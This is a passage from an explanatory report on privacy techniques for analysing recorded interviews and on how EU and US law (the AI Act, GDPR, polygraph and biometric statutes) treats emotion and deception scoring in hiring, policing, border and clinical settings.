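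*Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* measured how disguising voices affects speaker matching and speech recognition. With the standard method of the time, matching had an equal error rate of 15%, so the voices were still fairly easy to match. Adding random noise to the pitch and to the network's description of the speech raised that rate to 30%, and raised the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong from 5% to 7%. These figures don't measure how much emotion survived, and noise in the pitch could easily damage it. An employer who wants to score emotion from disguised voices would have to test the system on the same recordings before and after they are disguised.

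The most thorough disguise transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read the transcript. This removes the candidate's tone, pitch and timing, and with them any vocal sign of emotion. Franzreb and colleagues found that the method raised the equal error rate for conversation from 3.0–6.5% to 43–46%, close to guessing. In the earlier example with 1,000 strangers, the software would now wrongly match more than 400 of them and often miss the candidate.

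The disguise did less well on audiobooks, where the rate was only about 35%, because each person had read different books and the software could recognise their vocabulary. An earlier test of the same kind of disguise, using a smaller recognition network, gave a rate of 48.2%, which looked almost perfect. A voice that seems anonymous today may become identifiable when someone builds a better recogniser.

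Word choice also revealed something about where people came from, even though the synthetic voice had removed their accents. Speakers with Irish, American or Jamaican accents were easier to tell apart from everyone else than from one another. These tests deliberately ignore what people say about themselves, but a candidate who names her last employer and the month she left identifies herself whatever voice is used.

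Some disguises are designed to be reversible. The watermarking system hides information about the original speaker in the disguised speech, so that someone with the right software can recover it. This could settle a dispute about who gave an interview, but the candidate's anonymity then depends on who has that software.

### Training without pooling the recordings

Developers also need recordings to train their systems. In federated training, several employers each train a copy of the same network on their own recordings. Each sends a central server only the changes to its copy, and the server combines them and returns an improved version. No employer has to give its interviews to a competitor or to the developer.

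However, the changes a network learns from recordings can reveal those recordings. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) describes rebuilding short spoken commands, such as "yes", from the gradients, the numbers that tell a network how to change. The rebuilt sound was very close to the original when the network used mel spectrograms, but badly distorted when it used a more compressed description of the sound. An interview answer is much longer than a one-word command and should be harder to rebuild, but a developer can't assume it is safe.

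In *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images*, hospitals use a stricter method that gives the central server only a table of how similar the patients' faces are to one another. The server never receives the descriptions from which someone could rebuild a face. This works for matching a patient with similar cases, but a network that scores interviews would need more than a table of similarities.

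Federated training protects only the people whose recordings train the system. It doesn't stop the finished system from sending a later candidate's video to a server.

### Four designs for the same interview

Suppose an employer wants software to help assess a candidate's half-hour interview. The employer could give her a wristband, send the full video to a server, take measurements on her computer, or transcribe her words on her computer and delete the sound. The table assumes the software in the last two designs does what the employer promises.

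| | Wristband | Raw video on a server | Measurements from her computer | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No face or voice, but usually stored under her name | Face and voice | Often recoverable from facial points, pitch or gaze | Names, employers and word choice |
| Health information | Pulse and sweating | Pulse, plus visible or audible signs of illness | Little, unless the software measures the pulse | Only what she mentions |
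| Bystanders | None | Anyone in view or earshot | Few, if the software ignores other people | Any words the microphone catches |
| Covert use | Difficult | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Later reuse | New analyses of arousal | Almost any analysis | Limited by what the software measured | New analyses of her words |
| Accuracy lost | No words, face or voice, but the best measure of arousal | None | Probably small for acted emotion, unknown for real interviews | About 1 point for lies in one courtroom test, 7 to 8 for acted emotion |

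A camera is therefore not generally more private than a wristband. Raw video is worse on almost every row, and its only clear advantages are that it requires no contact and doesn't measure her sweating. A system that runs on her computer, measures a few facial movements and deletes everything else arguably reveals less about her health than a wristband does.

For most employers, using only the transcript looks like the best choice. In Şen and colleagues' test of automatic deception detection in court, the face and voice added almost nothing to the words, and HireVue gave up facial analysis for a similar reason. Leaving out the face and voice makes emotion harder to read, but few employers have a good reason to score a candidate's emotions.

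A transcript is still personal. Removing names and dates would make the candidate harder to identify, but it would also remove details a recruiter could check, which are among the more useful signs of honesty. The employer could keep the complete transcript and send the vendor a version without names. The vendor's software could still count the details she gave, and the recruiter could check them from the complete transcript.

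None of this prevents covert use. A candidate can see a wristband, but she can't tell from her screen whether the employer is keeping the video, keeping only a transcript or analysing nothing, so somebody has to tell her.

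## Consent and the law when an interview is analysed

To consent to software analysing her interview, a candidate needs to know about the analysis and its purpose, have a real choice, and be able to change her mind. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) likewise requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. For some kinds of interview analysis, though, legislators have decided that even clear consent should not count.

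### Agreeing to a recording and agreeing to an inference

A candidate who agrees to a recording probably expects a second recruiter to watch it. She has not agreed to let software measure her pulse or estimate whether she is lying. An employer should therefore ask for consent to the recording and the analysis separately, and let her accept one and refuse the other. The employer should ask again before running new software on the old video or training a network on it, because each is a new purpose.

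To decide whether to consent to the analysis, an interviewee needs to know what the system infers, who will see the result and how often it is wrong, including what share of the people it flags as deceptive are honest.

Withdrawing consent has practical limits. An employer can delete a video and its score, but a recruiter who has seen the score can't forget it, and deleting the video doesn't change a network already trained on the interview. The employer could hold each score back for a few days, so that a candidate who changes her mind can still stop anyone from seeing it.

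### An applicant, a suspect, an asylum seeker and a patient

A job applicant can be fully informed and still have no real choice. If refusing means losing the job, her "yes" shows only that she wants the job. Her consent is free only if the employer offers an equal alternative: an interview without the software, but with the same questions, interviewers, time to answer and judging criteria. The recruiter also shouldn't be able to tell that she refused, because he may wonder what she has to hide.

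An employer could hide refusals by also leaving some randomly chosen willing candidates unscored. If 20 of 200 candidates refuse and the employer leaves another 80 unscored, only one in five unscored candidates has refused. But if the employer can assess those 100 people fairly without the software, it will struggle to explain why it needs to analyse the other 100.

A police suspect has even less freedom. He may be under arrest and fear that refusing will look like guilt. Many police forces have to record interviews whether or not the suspect agrees, partly to protect suspects from coercion, so accepting the camera doesn't show that he accepts a lie detector. An equal alternative would be the ordinary recorded interview, with no mention of his refusal in the case file or in court.

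An asylum seeker may believe that refusing to have her interview analysed will send her back to the country she fled. The authority that will decide her case may also be the one explaining the analysis to her, through an interpreter. Even a well-translated consent form can't remove that pressure. The alternative to analysis is for an officer to assess her account and documents without a credibility score, and not to treat the missing score as a gap in her evidence.

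A therapy patient comes closest to giving valid consent, because therapist and patient usually want the same thing and no job or visa depends on the result. The therapist can explain the software over several sessions and switch it off whenever the patient asks. But some patients are in crisis, and others don't want to disappoint someone they rely on. Consenting and refusing are also no longer equal options if patients who refuse wait longer or pay more for treatment.

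### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text of the EU AI Act as amended in July 2026. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Under Article 3(34), biometric data is personal data that results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and it doesn't have to identify that person.

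Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

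The candidate's agreement makes no difference, because the article contains no exception for consent. The omission looks deliberate, since the ban on AI-made intimate images, which legislators added to the same article in 2026, has one. The Act also defines informed consent, but only for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems. Legislators apparently thought that employees and students were too dependent on the people asking for their consent to give it freely.

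The article doesn't mention recruitment, but the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices do. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, reports that the guidelines count hiring as part of the workplace and include virtual workplaces. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, so it doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text.

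The ban therefore covers a system that infers frustration from a candidate's voice, but not one that infers it from her typed answers. This is odd if the aim is to stop employers from judging people's feelings, since words are often the strongest sign of emotion. The distinction makes more sense as a limit on monitoring people's bodies, because people generally control their words better than their faces.

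The exceptions are narrow. The Forum explains that the medical exception covers therapeutic uses with approved medical devices, but not general monitoring for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud. An employer therefore can't rely on the safety exception to screen applicants for dishonesty on the grounds that a dishonest employee might steal.

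Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says that the ban doesn't cover emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't affect the employment relationship. So a candidate can rehearse at home with software that gives feedback on how nervous she looks, as long as the employer never receives that feedback.

### Where measurement becomes emotion recognition

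A developer might try to avoid the ban by measuring behaviour without naming a feeling. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give some idea of when this would work, because they interpret the same definition of emotion recognition, although they concern a different part of the Act. Under these guidelines, a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile is not using emotion recognition unless the software uses the smiles to infer happiness.

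Calling the result an attitude doesn't avoid the ban, because the draft treats an "angry attitude" like anger. A hiring system that turned smiles and a lively voice into a score for enthusiasm would very probably be banned. It is less clear whether the ban covers a network that predicts job performance directly from facial movements, without any emotion label. But many multimodal language models write notes before giving a score, and a note that the candidate "seems nervous" is an inference about emotion.

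The type of sensor makes little difference. The draft covers a smart watch that uses voice and heart rate to monitor its owner's mood, even if nobody else sees the result. An employer who infers a candidate's fear from her pulse would therefore gain no legal advantage under this rule by using a contactless webcam instead of a wristband.

### Whether a deception score is banned

The definition in Article 3(39) covers emotions and intentions, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers only to emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that legislators presumably intended this difference, and concludes that inferring intentions "seems to be left out of the prohibition". Lawyers also tend to read a ban narrowly when it carries heavy fines.

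Freshfields reports the opposite from the same guidelines, citing paragraph 245. There the Commission confirms that the ban also covers intentions, to bring it into line with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Forum notes that the Dutch data protection authority takes the same view. EPIC, an American privacy group, also describes the ban as covering systems that infer "emotions or intentions" in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024). *Teaching without emotions* argues that the ban may apply to automated assessments of emotions or intentions in education.

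Recital 44 of the Act, which gives the reasons for the ban, offers some support to each side. It states that systems inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data may discriminate, so the Forum is wrong to say that it doesn't mention intentions. But where it describes the ban itself, it refers only to detecting a person's emotional state.

Even if the ban covers intentions, a lie may not count as one. The Forum treats an intention as being about the future, such as an employee's plan to resign, while a candidate who lies about why she left her last job is describing the past. But a false statement is a lie only if the speaker means to mislead, so a system that separates lies from honest mistakes has to infer what the speaker intends at that moment.

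The dispute matters for a network that classifies people as "truthful" or "deceptive" directly from face and voice. Many systems infer emotions first, so an employer that used one on candidates would break the ban under either interpretation. The winner of the 2026 deception competition, for example, produced scores for conflicting and suppressed emotion before it predicted deception.

The Commission's reading seems the better one for such a network, because the reasons for the ban, weak science and unequal power, apply at least as strongly to lie detection as to reading emotions. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means. Until it does, an employer that buys a face- or voice-based lie detector for hiring is taking a serious legal risk.

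### Police, border and clinical interviews

The ban doesn't apply when police question a suspect or border guards interview a traveller, because neither interview concerns work or education. The Act treats lie detectors in these settings as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, document accuracy and make human oversight possible, and the authorities that use them will also have duties.

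Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the list of high-risk police systems, which includes "polygraphs or similar tools". The list applies only where other law permits such tools, so it doesn't itself authorise their use. The European Commission's examples include systems that assess a suspect's credibility from micro-expressions, eye movements or pupil size. Systems that help police assess a witness by checking a statement for consistency are also high-risk, because the Act separately lists tools that evaluate evidence.

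Software that transcribes a police interview and marks changes of tone is different, as long as it draws no conclusion about honesty. But a mark beside an answer could easily encourage officers to draw one themselves. The Commission adds that such software may still count as emotion recognition.

The European Commission gives the example of border-control software that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during an officer's interview and supplies a "supplementary credibility indicator". This software is high-risk even though the officer makes the decision. A system that rates the plausibility of an asylum seeker's story for the examiner is also high-risk. Plain transcription is not high-risk, and neither is software that shows word-for-word differences between two statements without judging whether they matter.

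Software used in clinical interviews is harder to classify. Software that reads sadness from a patient's face is emotion recognition and therefore high-risk. The draft guidelines say that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, but they still classify as high-risk a system that infers illness from the way patients walk and sorts them into categories. A system that screens for depression by sorting patients by signs in their faces and voices looks very similar, so it may be high-risk too.

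The draft EU guidelines on high-risk AI systems may still change. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), consultation was due to close on 23 June 2026, and the final version should appear before the duties for high-risk systems begin.

### What applies in December 2026

Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here, under the amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The reasons given in the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include delayed technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

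Since 2 August 2026, as scheduled, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this applies to live analysis and to recordings analysed later, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. But the notice doesn't have to state the purpose, so it can satisfy the Act without giving someone enough information to consent. Article 50(3) also exempts systems that the law allows for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, so police may not have to tell a suspect that they are using one.

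| Use in an interview | Status under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion score from a candidate's face or voice | Banned | In force since February 2025 |
| Score from a candidate's transcript | High-risk, as a recruitment tool | Duties begin in December 2027 |
| Credibility score in police questioning | High-risk | Duties begin in December 2027, and notice may not be required |
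| Credibility score from a traveller's or asylum seeker's face or voice | High-risk | Duties begin in December 2027, but notice is probably required now |
| Emotion score from a patient's face or voice | High-risk | Duties begin in December 2027, but notice is required now |

The high-risk duties will apply to a private company's existing system only if its design changes significantly after December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that if one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before that date, the supplier can keep selling unchanged units of it. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and change little afterwards.

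Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems meant for public authorities. The regulation puts that date in a paragraph about systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin, so it is better read as a deadline for those systems only. On that reading, a police force that bought a newly developed lie detector in 2028 would have to comply immediately.

### Data protection and automated decisions

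The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so a system has to comply with both. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal ground for using a candidate's data, and consent is a poor one. According to the GDPR's recitals, consent isn't free if someone can't refuse without suffering for it. It is also unlikely to be valid where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if a public authority is asking for it, as in an asylum interview.

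A separate directive (2016/680) applies to the police. Its recitals say that a person who has to comply with a legal obligation has no genuine choice, so the police need a basis in law rather than a suspect's consent.

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, so measurements of a frown may count as biometric data under that Act but fall outside the GDPR's special categories, because the employer isn't using them to identify anyone. A pulse reading that shows something about the candidate's health would be protected as health data. Using data in these categories generally requires explicit consent or one of a short list of other grounds, such as providing healthcare.

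Ordinary personal data has legal protection too. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Budapest Bank used software to analyse emotion in the voices of customers and employees on recorded calls. The Hungarian authority didn't explicitly classify the results as special-category biometric data, but it still found breaches of the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also stressed that employees were vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

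Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and rejecting a job applicant is a standard example. It makes exceptions for decisions that have the person's explicit consent, are necessary for a contract or are authorised by law. If an employer relies on either of the first two, the candidate can ask for human review and contest the decision.

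Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to the vendor of an interview system if recruiters almost always follow its scores. An employer that says its recruiters decide for themselves should therefore be able to show how often they depart from the score and why.

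### Lie detectors in American employment law

The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricts lie detectors at work. Most private employers may not require, request or suggest that an applicant take a lie detector test, or use the results of one. Congress, like the EU, decided that consent from someone who needs a job was not enough, so applicants can't sign this protection away in advance.

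The Act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar mechanical or electrical devices used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. Congress wrote this definition long before software could score a video interview, so a court would have to decide whether such software is a "device". The software probably should count as one, since a voice stress analyser also works from recorded sound and needs no contact with the body. A system that analyses only a transcript is less like the listed devices.

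The Act exempts government employers and allows private employers to use polygraph tests in some cases, such as when investigating a theft from the employer. The private exceptions apply only to polygraphs, so they would not cover a company that used video software. The Act concerns only employment, so it doesn't protect suspects, travellers or patients.

American federal law restricts tests of honesty but allows an employer to score enthusiasm or anger, while the European ban clearly covers enthusiasm and anger but may or may not cover honesty, depending on how its wording is read.

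A wider Massachusetts law, chapter 149, section 19B of the General Laws, forbids employers to use lie detector tests as a condition of employment. Its definition of such tests includes any device, mechanism, instrument or written examination that purports to help detect deception or assess honesty. Job application forms must also carry a notice of the ban.

Brendan Baker, who had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS, sued the company under this law over a HireVue video interview. He alleged that software had analysed his facial expressions and voice, that the questions and scoring were meant to assess his integrity, and that CVS had not given him the required notice. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*.

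In that ruling, the court decided only that the claim could continue if the allegations were true. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the interview was a lie detector test. The case does show that a vendor's wording matters, because a company that advertises its software as a way to find honest employees gives applicants evidence that the software purports to assess honesty, even if it does so badly.

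### Illinois and the meaning of a written release

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects voiceprints and scans of face geometry, among other identifiers. A company has to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release before it starts. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, they can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method.

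This protection for consent is weaker than it looks, because the Act's definition of a release includes one that an employee signs as a condition of employment. The law therefore doesn't ensure that workers can refuse and keep their jobs, although it does ensure that they know about the collection and that companies pay if they keep it secret.

Applicants have still sued an interview vendor under the Act. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, they alleged that the company had collected their facial geometry from recorded interviews without following these rules. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in February 2024.

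A second law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, has applied since 2020 to jobs based in Illinois. Employers that ask applicants to record interviews and use AI to analyse the videos must first give notice, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it assesses, and get consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and tell anyone who received a copy to do the same.

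The employer may not use AI to evaluate an applicant who refuses, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer another interview and contains no penalties of its own. A third law, which amended the state's Human Rights Act from January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring and forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect.

### Checking one hiring tool

An imaginary Boston vendor offers a tool to an employer with offices in Paris, Boston and Chicago. Candidates record their answers at home. The tool maps their faces, measures their voices and transcribes their words, then gives the recruiter scores for enthusiasm, honesty and how well each answer fits the job. The vendor says everyone clicks "I agree" before starting.

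The AI Act applies in the Paris case even though the vendor is American, because it also covers systems whose output is used in the Union. Clicking to consent does not make the analysis lawful, because the Act's ban has no consent exception.

| Feature | Paris | Boston | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm from face and voice | Banned | No lie-detector ban applies unless the score is also used to judge honesty | Notice, explanation and consent, plus a written release for face geometry or a voiceprint |
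| Honesty from face and voice | Banned on the Commission's reading, disputed on the Forum's | Very probably unlawful under state law, and probably under federal law | Probably unlawful under federal law |
| Honesty from the transcript | Outside the ban, but high-risk from December 2027 | Probably unlawful under state law | Federal position uncertain, and state notice and consent rules apply |
| Fit of the answers, from the transcript | Outside the ban, but high-risk from December 2027 | No lie-detector ban applies | Notice, explanation and consent |

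The employer should remove the enthusiasm and honesty scores everywhere. Keeping the enthusiasm score in the United States would mean judging American candidates by a method that the employer can't lawfully use on French ones, and with little evidence that it works. The employer would lose little by also removing the honesty score from the transcript, because recruiters can check a degree or a previous job directly.

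The only score left is for how well the answers fit the job. The vendor can then switch off the face and voice measurements, transcribe the words on the candidate's computer and send the employer only the text. This avoids the European ban and the Illinois rules on face geometry and voiceprints. If no video reaches the employer, the employer could argue that the Illinois video-interview law doesn't apply either, but giving notice and asking for consent is safer and takes little effort.

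The Paris office still needs a legal basis other than consent for using the transcripts, a stated period for keeping them, and recruiters who read the answers before making a decision. The privacy risks are likely to be high, and if they are, the office has to assess them before it starts. The GDPR already applies, but the AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply if the office buys the tool before December 2027 and the vendor makes no significant changes to it.

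The employer has to decide what happens to a candidate who doesn't click "I agree". In Chicago, the law bars the employer from analysing her video, but not from rejecting her. In all three cities, the employer should offer her the same questions and have a recruiter mark her answers by the same criteria. The vendor should remove the setting that ends the application when she says no.
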